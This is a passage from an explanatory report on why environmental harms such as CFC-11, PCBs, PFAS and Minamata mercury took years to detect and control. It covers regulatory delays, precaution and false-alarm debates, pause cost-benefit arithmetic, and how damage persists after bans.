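They could tell from the total amount in the atmosphere. Natural processes destroy about a fifty-second of the CFC-11 in the air each year. The emissions are whatever makes up the difference between this loss and the decline that scientists observe:

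emissions = amount in the air ÷ 52 − observed yearly decline

The air held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11, and natural processes removed about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 46,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 54,000. Emissions averaged about that much from 2002 to 2012, and leaks from old foam and refrigerators could account for them. For 2014 to 2016, Montzka's team calculated emissions of about 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000, even though leaks from old equipment should have been declining by then.

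A change in the winds could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11, by altering how quickly air moves between the stratosphere and the ground. The team accepted that this explained part of the slowdown. But the northern hemisphere's excess of CFC-11 over the southern hemisphere had grown, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 also rose and fell with industrial gases from East Asia.

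Researchers then narrowed the search using stations closer to the source. Instruments on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used weather models to trace the air backwards, then calculated which pattern of emissions best fitted the spikes. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the banned gas.

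Global emissions were back to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Axios' *UN report* (2023) attributes the rogue emissions mainly to factories in northeastern China. The measurements show only that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase. Nobody has located the rest, because no station was near enough to detect it.

It took about six years to discover the renewed emissions and about one more for them to fall sharply. That is far quicker than the original 54 and two years, but in 2012 scientists already knew that CFC-11 destroys ozone and how. Only the source was unknown, and a ban was already in force. Six years is therefore closer to a best case for a global network than to a typical time for finding an unmodelled pathway.

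### Measurements against reports

Researchers now use the same method to check what governments and companies report, and sometimes the results support those reports. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found evidence in atmospheric measurements that China's phase-out of CFC-12 had succeeded.

The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals, though countries must report the amounts (Reimann and colleagues, 2026). SciTechDaily says governments allowed this partly because industry estimated that very little would leak. The usual assumption was 0.5 per cent of production. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann's team estimates typical losses at 3.6 per cent, about seven times as much,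 while feedstock production is rising. They calculate that if this continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than expected.

There is a similar gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Protocol also controls. The UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that governments discussed this gap in Kigali in November 2026 and asked for more analysis. At the same meeting they considered new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, where there are few, but took no decision because they could not agree on terms for the host countries.

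The ground network that tracks the ozone layer is also shrinking, according to a WMO warning reported in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Recovery will need monitoring for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives about 2066 as the expected date for a return to 1980 levels over Antarctica, based on the 2022 edition of the scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. The sponsors have released the executive summary of the newest edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and plan to publish the full report at the end of 2026.

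The loss of monitoring stations is a particular problem for detecting harms through pathways that nobody has modelled. Satellites can replace many ozone readings, but nobody can later recover the measurements a closed station would have made.

### PCBs and the unexplained peaks

Chemists found PCBs in the environment by accident, without a theory to guide them. In 1964 Sören Jensen of Stockholm University began measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife. His equipment separated each sample into its components and passed them through an electron capture detector, Lovelock's invention, which recorded a peak for every chlorine compound. Besides the peaks for DDT, Jensen kept seeing others that he couldn't identify.

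The unidentified peaks might have been breakdown products of DDT or a related pesticide. Jensen ruled this out by finding the same peaks in museum eagle feathers that predated DDT spraying in Sweden. He eventually matched the peaks to PCBs and announced the result in 1966. He had also found PCBs in hair from his own family.

The discovery came after PCBs had been on sale for about 37 years. It was only an early warning, but it came six years before Sweden restricted them and ten years before attribution.

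Luck played a large part in the detection of PCBs, which showed up in a test for DDT because both contain chlorine. The same detector would have responded weakly or not at all to a poison without chlorine or a similar element. Jensen also chose to investigate the extra peaks, when he could have reported only the DDT.

The detection of PFAS followed the same pattern, but more slowly. Bowles recounts that scientists found unidentified fluorine compounds in the blood of workers at the manufacturer 3M in the mid-1970s, but that laboratories could not measure individual PFAS accurately until the 1990s. Between 1999 and 2001, researchers tested tissue from marine mammals that had stranded during the previous decade, and often found PFOS, one of the main PFAS. Because the tissue had been stored, they did not need to spend another decade collecting animals.

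Bowles argues that monitoring should look for subtle changes beyond known types of hazard, so that such discoveries depend less on luck. It is hard to decide which unexplained signals to pursue. Jensen had only a handful of unexplained peaks, but the team that soaked tyre tread in water had more than 2,000 chemical signals and used the salmon deaths to guide its search. Modern instruments detect far more unexplained signals than anyone can investigate without a dying animal or a theory to narrow the search.

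### Faster detection and faster control

These cases involve several advantages that people often run together as "good science" or "political will". They act on different parts of the delay.

| What helped | Example | What it mainly shortened |
|---|---|---|
| A theory that named the route | Farman's team could blame chlorine in the paper that reported the hole | Time from first signal to attribution, and then control |
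| A baseline from before the damage | Ozone readings at Halley Bay since the 1950s | Time to a convincing first signal |
| An archive of samples | Eagle feathers from before DDT | Time to rule out other causes |
| Few producers | A small number of companies made most CFCs | Control |
| Available substitutes | Other propellants for spray cans | Control |

People who have a baseline but no theory of the cause can watch a decline for decades, as happened with birds of prey exposed to DDT and with coho salmon near Seattle. Between 1974 and 1985, a theory without a baseline was enough to get CFCs out of spray cans in a few countries, but not out of refrigerators.

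CFC producers and substitutes mattered once governments wanted to act on the ozone hole, though they played no part in finding it. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop replacements within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Negotiators therefore had to win over a few firms rather than millions of refrigerator owners.

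The CFC-11 episode suggests that emissions can be cut quickly even when there are many producers. The gas probably came from many small foam makers, who chose it because it was cheap, yet emissions fell within about a year of the discovery. The treaty already existed, and most of the known emissions came from one country whose government could enforce the treaty.

The ozone case had nearly all of these advantages at once, so no one can say how much each contributed to the Montreal Protocol. The theory is probably the hardest to reproduce for the next product. A government can fund monitoring stations and store frozen samples without knowing what they will reveal, but it can't ensure that someone will think of the right reaction. Even for CFCs, two chemists thought of it only after Lovelock had found the gas everywhere he measured.

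## Why a known cause is not stopped at once

In the nine cases dated earlier, authorities took a median of two years to act after researchers found the cause, but they took 10 years at Minamata and 12 for PFOA in American drinking water. In both cases, the companies responsible had evidence that outsiders lacked. Slow procedures and demands for more proof can add years even when all the evidence is public.

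### What the makers of PFAS knew

3M began making PFOA and the closely related chemical PFOS around 1950, and DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon. Company studies in the 1960s and 1970s found harm in animals and workers. *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (Grandjean, 2018) traces what happened to several later findings.

| Year | Finding | When others learned of it |
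|---|---|---|
| 1978 | PFOA damaged the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes of monkeys | The EPA received the report in 2000 |
| 1978 | Monkeys died at every dose of PFOS, so the researchers ended the study early | The EPA received the report in 2000 |
| 1981 | Blood from the umbilical cord of a worker's baby contained PFAS | About 20 years later |
| 1992 | Workers with more PFOA in their blood had fewer white blood cells | A medical thesis reported it, but no journal did |
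| 1993 | Goats passed PFOS into their milk | The study stayed unpublished; other researchers later found PFAS in human milk |

Some of this was not strictly secret. A short review article mentioned the industry's monkey studies in 1980, and anyone could in principle have read the thesis. Its author also drafted a journal article, which never appeared. Company papers contain the remark that "we're working with" the author on some of the wording.

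Since 1977, American law has required companies to tell the EPA promptly about information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $16.5 million over claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, including the finding on umbilical cord blood, which was by then 24 years old.

The monkey studies had little effect even after 2000. Researchers who found that PFAS weakened the immune systems of mice did not cite these studies, although the EPA could have supplied copies. In 2009 the EPA called the evidence on PFOA in people "inconclusive", and neither it nor the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) mentioned the monkey studies in its assessment that year. Most independent research on PFAS appeared only after about 2008.

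In 2012 Grandjean and his colleagues reported that children with twice as much PFOS and PFOA in their blood had up to 50 per cent fewer antibodies after vaccination. A later calculation from these data put the safe level below what most people already had in their blood. Officials at first set the calculation aside because the study had no unexposed comparison group. Nobody could have found such a group because everyone had already been exposed, as American children had been to lead.

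Grandjean is not a neutral historian, since he led the study of children and wrote an expert report on PFAS, which he cites for some of the company documents. But the dates of the monkey studies and of their arrival at the EPA do not depend on his opinion. The attribution came in 2012, 34 years after those studies, and the EPA did not have the reports for the first 22 of those years.

Earlier disclosure might not have led to an early ban. The monkeys received large doses, and in 1978 nobody outside the industry knew that the public was absorbing these particular chemicals. But an academic chemist had found an unidentified fluorine compound in human blood in 1968, and someone who had seen both results would have had good reason to investigate.

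### Why producers see the evidence first

Secrecy explains only part of this pattern. In *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation*, Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2026) argue that companies and universities study chemicals for different reasons and therefore at different times. A company has to test a product before selling it and investigate when its workers fall ill. Academic researchers need funding, a way to measure a chemical and publishable results, so they tend to study it only after it is suspected of causing harm.

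By 1930, studies of factory workers had shown that asbestos dust scarred their lungs, but the cancer risk became widely recognized only in the 1950s and 1960s, when doctors began to see the disease outside workplaces.

A chemical that promises little profit and arouses little suspicion may go unstudied. Apart from tests that regulators required, scientists have looked in the environment for fewer than 20,000 of the roughly 350,000 registered chemicals and mixtures. Some of this neglect is sensible, since nobody can study everything. But suspicion depends on what researchers can already measure, so a harmful chemical can seem unimportant because no laboratory can detect it.

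Public funding has not made up for the lack of research on hazards. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that the European Union spent €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and that only about 3 per cent of it went to studying possible hazards.

Regulators also find company studies easier to use because companies usually follow standard test guidelines, which make results simple to check and compare, while academics often design their own methods. Coria and colleagues point out that a standard test looks for effects chosen in advance. A producer can therefore submit a complete and honest set of results that contains nothing about an unforeseen pathway.

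Since 2021, companies and laboratories in the EU have had to notify EFSA when they plan a study for a regulatory application. If a company leaves the study out of its application without a good reason, officials can reject the application or delay it by six months. This makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, but nobody has yet shown that the evidence reaching regulators has become more complete. The rule also would not have covered much of the early evidence on PFAS, which came from tests of workers' blood that companies do not run to support an application.

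Coria and colleagues go further and propose that regulators commission independent tests before approval. They also propose watchlists, which would let agencies demand monitoring or impose temporary limits while use is still small.

### What Chisso knew at Minamata

In July 1959, Kumamoto University found that organic mercury was causing the disease at Minamata. Chisso, which owned the factory there, disputed the finding but then confirmed it in private. Hajime Hosokawa, the head of the company's hospital, had been feeding cats food mixed with the factory's waste water. In October 1959, a cat that had eaten waste from the acetaldehyde plant developed the symptoms of the disease. Managers told Hosokawa to stop the experiments, and the company did not publish the result.

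That December, Chisso installed a waste-water treatment system and presented it as the solution, but it did not remove the dissolved organic mercury. The same month, patients' families accepted small payments and gave up the right to claim more, even if the factory later turned out to be the cause. The factory's acetaldehyde output peaked in 1960.

A second outbreak appeared in 1965 in Niigata, downstream of another company's factory that used the same process. Chisso stopped using the process in May 1968, after a newer one had made it obsolete. The government officially named the cause four months later. Hosokawa described the cat experiment to a court in 1970, shortly before he died.

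The government had enough evidence to act without Hosokawa's cat experiment. The health ministry's advisers had concluded in November 1959 that an organic mercury compound was to blame, but the ministry disbanded the research group, and the trade ministry defended an industry it considered vital to economic growth. Chisso's secrecy about the experiment still mattered, because industry scientists were offering other explanations, such as explosives dumped after the war, and the company's own result would have been very hard to explain away. Secrecy at Minamata helped to delay control after the cause was known, whereas secrecy about PFAS mainly delayed finding the cause.

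### The rules on PFAS in late 2026

In 2009 the EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 400 nanograms of PFOA per litre. It lowered the figure to 70 in 2016, and in 2024 it set binding limits of 4 nanograms each for PFOA and PFOS. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would keep these two limits but planned to give water utilities until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet them. It also planned to withdraw the limits on several other PFAS. The United States has no federal ban on PFAS as a group, though states including Maine and Minnesota have begun to ban them in consumer products.

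The EU restricted PFOS in 2006 and banned most uses of PFOA in 2020. Since January 2026, drinking water in the EU may contain at most 100 nanograms per litre of 20 PFAS combined. The EU also limits four PFAS in certain foods.

In November 2026, the European Court of Auditors published *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)*, a critical review of the EU's rules on PFAS. Companies make and use more than 1,400 PFAS, and many remain unregulated. The Court also found that a third of member states had carried out no targeted checks between 2020 and 2025 to enforce the restrictions on PFAS under chemicals law.

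Manufacturers often replace a banned PFAS with another one, so five European countries proposed to restrict all PFAS at once. They registered their intention in July 2021 and submitted the full proposal in 2023. A committee of the European Chemicals Agency adopted the final scientific opinion on 19 November 2026. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* describes the process as almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due early in 2027.

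The wider proposal may have slowed narrower ones. According to the auditors, the EU has started no other new procedure to restrict PFAS since the countries made that proposal. This will probably have been worthwhile if the general restriction takes effect soon, but if governments weaken or postpone it, they will have lost several years in which they could have restricted the worst remaining substances.

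### How long the procedure takes

Three groups have measured how long the EU takes to restrict a chemical, and their figures range from five years to almost 23.

The auditors' figure, an average of five years to restrict one PFAS, comes from an official body with no obvious stake in the answer, although auditors do look for failings. The medical and environmental researchers Bourguignon, Parent and colleagues used their figure in *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children* (2018) to argue that pregnant women need protective advice now, because regulation will come too late. The longest figures, summarised by the Food Packaging Forum in 2022, come from the European Environmental Bureau, a coalition of environmental groups that campaigns for faster bans.

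| Compiled by | What they measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | Procedure to restrict one PFAS | 5 years on average |
| Bourguignon and colleagues | From official listing as a "substance of very high concern" to the phase-out date | 7 years on average |
| European Environmental Bureau | Whole process of restricting a chemical | 19 years 3 months |
| European Environmental Bureau | Whole process of phasing out a chemical by requiring special permission to use it | 22 years 11 months |

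The European Environmental Bureau's figures need the most caution. Its staff added together the median times for each step, which does not give the median for the whole process. The main EU chemicals law took effect only in 2007, so no chemical could have spent 19 years under it by 2022. The 19-year figure is better read as a projection for a chemical that spends a typical time at every step. The subtitle of the same analysis gives the time as "a decade".

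The average of seven years is probably too low. It covers 52 substances that already had a phase-out date and leaves out 42 that officials had listed between late 2013 and mid-2017 but not yet given a date. The process was also slowing, from 6.5 years for substances listed in 2008–2010 to 7.7 years for those listed in 2011–2013. Officials were handling about ten substances a year. At that pace, the 1,400 PFAS in use would take them 140 years, even if they handled nothing else.

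Even five years is longer than the median control lag of two years in the nine famous cases. This is probably because governments face more pressure to act quickly when vultures are dying or young women have cancer than when the only evidence against a chemical comes from the laboratory.

The campaigners blame companies that submit incomplete data, agency scientists who keep asking for more data, and the European Commission, which often misses its three-month legal deadline for drafting a decision. The European Chemicals Agency replies that it must confirm a hazard before anyone can restrict it, and that companies need to update their data. The agency completed 30 per cent more assessments in 2021 than in 2020.

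The auditors' findings support the complaint about data. EU law rests on the principle "no data, no market", but the auditors conclude that this has largely remained theory for PFAS. Companies have sold most of these chemicals without supplying enough information to judge the hazard. The missing data then become a reason for delay, so a company that supplies too little information can gain years of sales.

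### How much proof to ask for

In 1957, local officials asked Japan's health ministry whether they could use the food safety law to ban the sale of fish from Minamata Bay. People who ate the fish were falling ill, though nobody yet knew which poison was responsible. The ministry refused because there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the bay were poisonous, a standard that no investigator could have met and that a ban did not require.

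Experts can also disagree about how to interpret the same evidence. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely…* (Chartres, Sass and colleagues, 2022) compares the blood serum levels of PFOA that four agencies considered safe between 2016 and 2018.

| Agency | Safe level (nanograms per millilitre) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch public health institute | 89 | Liver damage in animals |
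| EPA | 30 | Animal studies |
| EFSA | 9 | Raised cholesterol in people |
| German environment agency | 2 | Studies of people |

The highest level set by the agencies is about 45 times the lowest. A later Dutch analysis found that the agencies had not properly documented why they preferred animal evidence to human evidence, or the reverse. A company facing a restriction can cite the most lenient assessment, and a government can wait for the agencies to agree.

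The choice of statistical test can also affect whether regulators recognise a risk. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic in 2015, while the EPA and EFSA did not consider it a carcinogen. They disagreed partly over animal studies in which tumours became more common as the dose rose, but no single dose group differed significantly from the untreated animals. Under the EPA's guidelines, either a significant trend across doses or a significant difference in a single dose group counts as evidence against chance. Chartres and colleagues object that the agencies in effect asked for both, which reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real cancer risk. Their paper came from a workshop that public interest groups helped to organise. Whether glyphosate causes cancer remains disputed.

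The precautionary principle is meant to settle how much proof is enough to act. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The EU has the principle in its treaties, and France added it to its constitution in 2005. The Rio wording leaves open whether a 5 per cent chance of harm is enough to justify a ban, or whether it must be 50 per cent.

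Advocates of early action argue that restricting a harmless product does less damage than failing to restrict a harmful one. Hansen and Tickner think that officials can quickly notice and reverse a needless restriction, which usually affects few companies, whereas damage from a harmful product can last for decades. The European Environment Agency adds that producers pay little of the cost of the harm they cause, so they have a reason to keep selling while the evidence is in dispute. The lead industry's demand for proof of actual harm allowed it to keep selling for half a century.

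Critics reply that restrictions can also do harm. Nitrites in cured meat, for instance, can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In the late 1970s American officials considered a ban but instead lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Cured meat now contains about a fifth as much leftover nitrite as before. A ban might have prevented some deaths from cancer but caused others from botulism. A substitute for a banned chemical can also be harmful.

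The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued that the principle is incoherent as a rule for decisions, but Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) rejects his argument. In practice, a regulator who always puts avoiding catastrophe first cannot accept even a tiny increase in risk for an enormous benefit. Most real versions of the principle avoid this problem by calling for measures in proportion to the threat, but someone then has to weigh costs against benefits.

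### The dispute over false alarms

If regulators often restricted harmless products, that would be a strong argument for waiting. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for such cases in the literature and asked experts for more. They gathered 88 cases, which Hansen and Tickner discussed again in 2013.

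The team applied the two conditions described earlier: a measure had been imposed, and there was high confidence that the risk was absent. To check the second, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, then at individual studies. Hansen and Tickner list the verdict on each case, and the totals are as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
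| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Measure that reduced one risk but could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were very different from one another.

| Case | What American authorities did | Why it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant extra maize, expecting the disease to ruin much of the crop | The disease returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed |
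| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people | The epidemic never came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a cancer warning on the sweetener | It causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to work in people |
| Food irradiation, from 1968 | Withdrew permission for irradiated bacon and approved no other foods until the 1980s | Expert reviews found that irradiated food was safe to eat |

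This report defines a false alarm as a restriction on something that proved harmless. Only saccharin and food irradiation meet that definition. The other two were preparations for a disaster that did not happen.

The swine flu programme was the most damaging. The federal government spent more than $100 million on it and later paid $83 million in compensation. Between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At the rate for vaccinated people, there would have been 200 to 400 cases among 40 million people.

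Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, agrees that counting such cases is an excellent idea but objects to the team's method. In his view, they labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. They also counted the fear of dioxin as justified because officials had assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil. By such criteria even a nonexistent risk could qualify as real, which might explain why the team found so few false alarms.

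Some of the 28 verdicts look doubtful. The list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American regulators consider generally safe. It also includes homocysteine, a substance in the blood that some doctors blamed for heart disease, although large trials later found that lowering it did not prevent heart attacks. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

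If Cox is right, many of the 28 cases belong in the uncertain group, which would then be by far the largest, but his criticism does not show that there were more than four false alarms. If all 32 cases in the uncertain group had proved harmless, and authorities had restricted every one of them, there would have been 36 false alarms instead of four.

That range is unlikely to narrow much, because proving that something is harmless is hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Researchers also have little reason to keep testing a banned product.

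Also, even if every verdict were correct, the list would not show how often regulators are wrong when they restrict a product, because most of its 88 cases come from a few books and articles by people who thought society was too fearful. Their examples included ozone depletion, PCBs and mercury in fish. A low score on the list shows that these critics chose many bad examples.

The study therefore refutes the claim that well-known examples prove precaution to be mostly needless. It does not support the team's broader conclusion that false alarms are rare and are not a reasonable argument against precaution.

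### When a pause is worth its cost

A regulator can sometimes suspend sales of a product temporarily instead of banning it permanently or doing nothing. Suppose a scientist publishes a plausible reason to think that a product is harmful, and a one-year test, which will take place either way, can settle the question. The regulator must then decide whether to stop sales during the test.

Let *p* be the chance that the product is harmful. If it is, a year of sales does net harm *h*, which is the damage minus any benefit. If it is harmless, a year of sales brings a benefit *b*. A pause then prevents an expected harm of *p* × *h* and sacrifices an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *b*, so it is worthwhile when

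*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

With *p* = 0.1, *h* = 20 and *b* = 1, the pause prevents an expected harm of 2.0 and gives up an expected benefit of 0.9, so it is worthwhile. Yet in nine out of ten such cases the regulator will have stopped a harmless product, and critics will count each one as another false alarm.

The break-even point is *p* = *b* / (*b* + *h*), which here is 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. A warning that implies a lower chance of harm does not justify a pause. If a regulator paused 100 such products, each with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, it would prevent about 200 units of harm and lose about 90 units of benefit. If the chance were only 1 per cent, it would prevent about 20 units of harm and lose about 99 units of benefit.

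The calculation depends on several assumptions, and real cases often break them.

Waiting for a test is easier to justify when it can settle the question within a year. Vultures that ate meat containing diclofenac died within days, so a pause to test the drug would have done little harm. No one-year test could have shown that diethylstilbestrol was safe, because cancers in the daughters of women who took it appeared more than a decade later. The saccharin warning stayed on American packets until 2000. Hansen and Tickner conclude that more research would not have prevented any of the four false alarms.

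An imperfect test can be good enough to end a pause in sales. Suppose a test never flags a harmless product but detects only 80 per cent of harmful ones. If it finds nothing, the chance that the product is harmful falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, and sales should resume. If the test detects only half of harmful products and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5.3 per cent, which is just above the break-even point, and the pause should continue. With these numbers, a test must detect at least 55 per cent of harmful products for a clear result to end the pause.

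Sometimes a product won't be tested unless its sales are paused, because a company that can go on selling has little reason to hurry, as the missing data on PFAS suggest. If the pause leads to the test, its value also includes the harm it prevents in all the later years. In other cases, a pause can keep researchers from collecting evidence, because they can detect some harms only by following people who use the product.

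**The figures for harm and benefit include everything that follows from the decision.** If people switch to a more dangerous substitute during the pause, *h* is smaller than it looks and may be negative. If the product persists in the environment, *h* must include the damage that one year's sales will do long afterwards. If the pause would bankrupt a small producer, the loss is greater than one year's benefit.

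A temporary measure needs a date on which it lapses unless officials renew it. Otherwise, it can continue for years after the chance of harm has become too low to justify it. Food irradiation, for example, had to wait until the 1980s for new approvals.

**People can agree roughly on the numbers.** A manufacturer might put the chance of harm at 1 per cent, which gives 0.2 against 0.99, while campaigners might put it at 50 per cent, which gives 10 against 0.5. The formula does not resolve that dispute, but it shows that the two sides need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 4.8 per cent. The formula also adds up gains and losses whoever bears them, so a small profit for many customers can outweigh a severe injury to a few strangers.

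Somebody also has to suspect the pathway before anyone can estimate *p*. The formula could have helped with CFCs in 1974, once Molina and Rowland had published their theory. It would not have helped Indian officials in 1994, because nobody had yet suggested that a painkiller for cattle might kill vultures.

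## How damage grows during the delay and outlasts the stop

The length of a delay is a poor measure of the damage, which also depends on how fast the product spreads before authorities stop it and how long the product or its effects last afterwards. By 2007, a year after India banned diclofenac for livestock, 99.9 per cent of the country's white-backed vultures were gone, though farmers had used the drug widely for only about 12 years. American drinking water had no binding limit on PFOA for 73 years, but nobody has recorded a comparable population collapse from it.

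### How use adds up

Suppose sales of a new product start at one tonne a year and double every seven years. If *u* is the starting rate, *D* the doubling time and *t* the number of years since deployment, then

yearly use = *u* × 2^(*t*/*D*)

total use so far = *u* × (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1)

The second formula adds up the first over all the years since deployment, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

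| Years since deployment | Yearly use (tonnes) | Total use so far (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 10 |
| 14 | 4 | 30 |
| 21 | 8 | 71 |
| 28 | 16 | 151 |
| 35 | 32 | 313 |

A ban in year 21 instead of year 28 shortens the delay by a quarter but cuts total use by 53 per cent. Even a short lag between finding the cause and imposing a ban can add substantially to total use. If scientists find the cause in year 26 and the ban follows two years later, those two years make up 7 per cent of the delay and 19 per cent of the use.

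More of a product can be used during a shorter delay if its use grows faster. Total use reaches 89 tonnes in ten years if annual use doubles every two years, but only 61 tonnes in 28 years if it doubles every 14 years.

CFC output grew at least as fast as that of the product in the table. World output of the two main CFCs rose about twentyfold between 1950 and 1974, doubling every five or six years. So roughly half of all the CFCs ever made were less than six years old when Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974.

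A product's sales can't keep doubling forever. Once they level off, each further year of delay adds the same amount of use. Damage may also rise more slowly than use. When nearly all the vultures are dead, another year of diclofenac can kill very few, so a ban in the last years prevents much less damage than the table suggests.

### What is left after a ban

If a substance stays in the environment for an average of *T* years, and a constant fraction of it disappears each year, the share left *t* years after the last release is exp(−*t*/*T*). CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about 52 years in the air, so half of it is left after about 36 years and a tenth after about 120.

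These figures assume that releases stop completely, which they rarely do. The amount of CFC-11 in the air fell by only about 0.9 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012 because old foam and refrigerators kept leaking it. At that pace, the amount would take about 77 years to halve.

Mercury is harder to get rid of because it is an element and never breaks down. It settles from the air onto land and sea, and some of it evaporates and settles again. Hocherman and colleagues cite a model in which about 60 per cent of the mercury now settling out of the air comes from old human emissions that have returned to the air. The model predicts that even if all new emissions stopped, old deposits would keep adding mercury to the air for centuries. In another study they cite, each five-year delay in cutting emissions makes the cuts 14 per cent less effective, because more mercury builds up in soil and water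 during the delay. Both results depend on estimates of past emissions, many of which nobody measured at the time.

Phosphorus built up over a few decades in the basin of the Yangtze, China's longest river, but researchers estimate that it could take centuries to millennia to return to its original level.

Harm can also keep appearing after the substance is gone. Diethylstilbestrol, for example, was still causing new cancers years after American regulators acted against it in 1971. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for species that past damage has doomed but that have not yet died out. Hocherman and colleagues report that these species can take from a few years to several centuries to die out.

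### When removing the cause is not enough

In all these cases except extinction, people can expect conditions to improve with time once the releases stop. Some ecosystems, such as the Baltic Sea, do not recover even then because the damage has begun to sustain itself, which is called hysteresis.

Nitrogen and phosphorus from farms and sewage feed algae in the Baltic. When the algae die, they sink, and the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen in the deep water. Without oxygen, the seabed releases stored phosphorus, and microbes remove less nitrogen from the water. Both changes leave more nutrients for the next bloom of algae. The surrounding countries have reduced the nutrients they discharge, but the sea has been slow to recover. Reducing discharges to the level of an earlier decade may not return the sea to its condition at that time, so countries may have to cut further.

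Hysteresis and slow decay are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Nutrients can take several decades to travel from a field through groundwater to the sea, so the Baltic would have recovered slowly even without the feedback. An official who sees no improvement ten years after a cut in nutrients may not know whether to wait or to cut more. Hocherman and colleagues note that this is especially difficult when the official target is a particular state of the water instead of a trend.

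A longer delay can make damage harder to reverse. In simulations of fisheries, the longer managers wait to limit fishing, the larger the cuts must be and the longer they must last, and if managers wait too long, the stock collapses.

Recovery can also be slow because animals breed slowly. Diclofenac disappears quickly, but a pair of vultures raises at most one chick a year.

### From lead to MTBE

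A ban often creates a market for a substitute, and the substitute may cause harm of its own. Specialists call this "regrettable substitution".

American refiners began adding MTBE to petrol in 1979 to replace lead. According to Halden, amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 required cleaner fuels in the most polluted cities. From 1995, petrol in many of those cities had to contain oxygen-rich additives, and refiners typically chose MTBE. But MTBE dissolves easily in water and barely sticks to soil, so when underground tanks leaked, the MTBE reached wells before the rest of the petrol. Even very small amounts make water taste unpleasant. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, closed wells that had supplied about half its water.

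California banned MTBE in 1999 because it had contaminated groundwater, and a federal bill in 2000 proposed to phase it out by 2006. European refiners continued to use it after that. A clean-air rule had sped up the spread of MTBE. Even so, replacing lead with MTBE was almost certainly worthwhile, since polluted wells are a much smaller harm than losing hundreds of millions of IQ points.

### From CFCs to trifluoroacetic acid

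According to Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues in *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*, chemists developed CFCs in the 1920s to replace ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, refrigerants whose problems included fire, corrosion and poisoning.

When the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, many manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These contain no chlorine, so they do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Car makers began using one of them, HFC-134a, in air conditioners in the early 1990s. Over a century, it warms the climate roughly 1,500 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Scientists already knew about this effect in 1990. HFC-134a was still an improvement, because the CFC it replaced damaged the ozone layer and was several times worse for the climate. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs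 in 2016.

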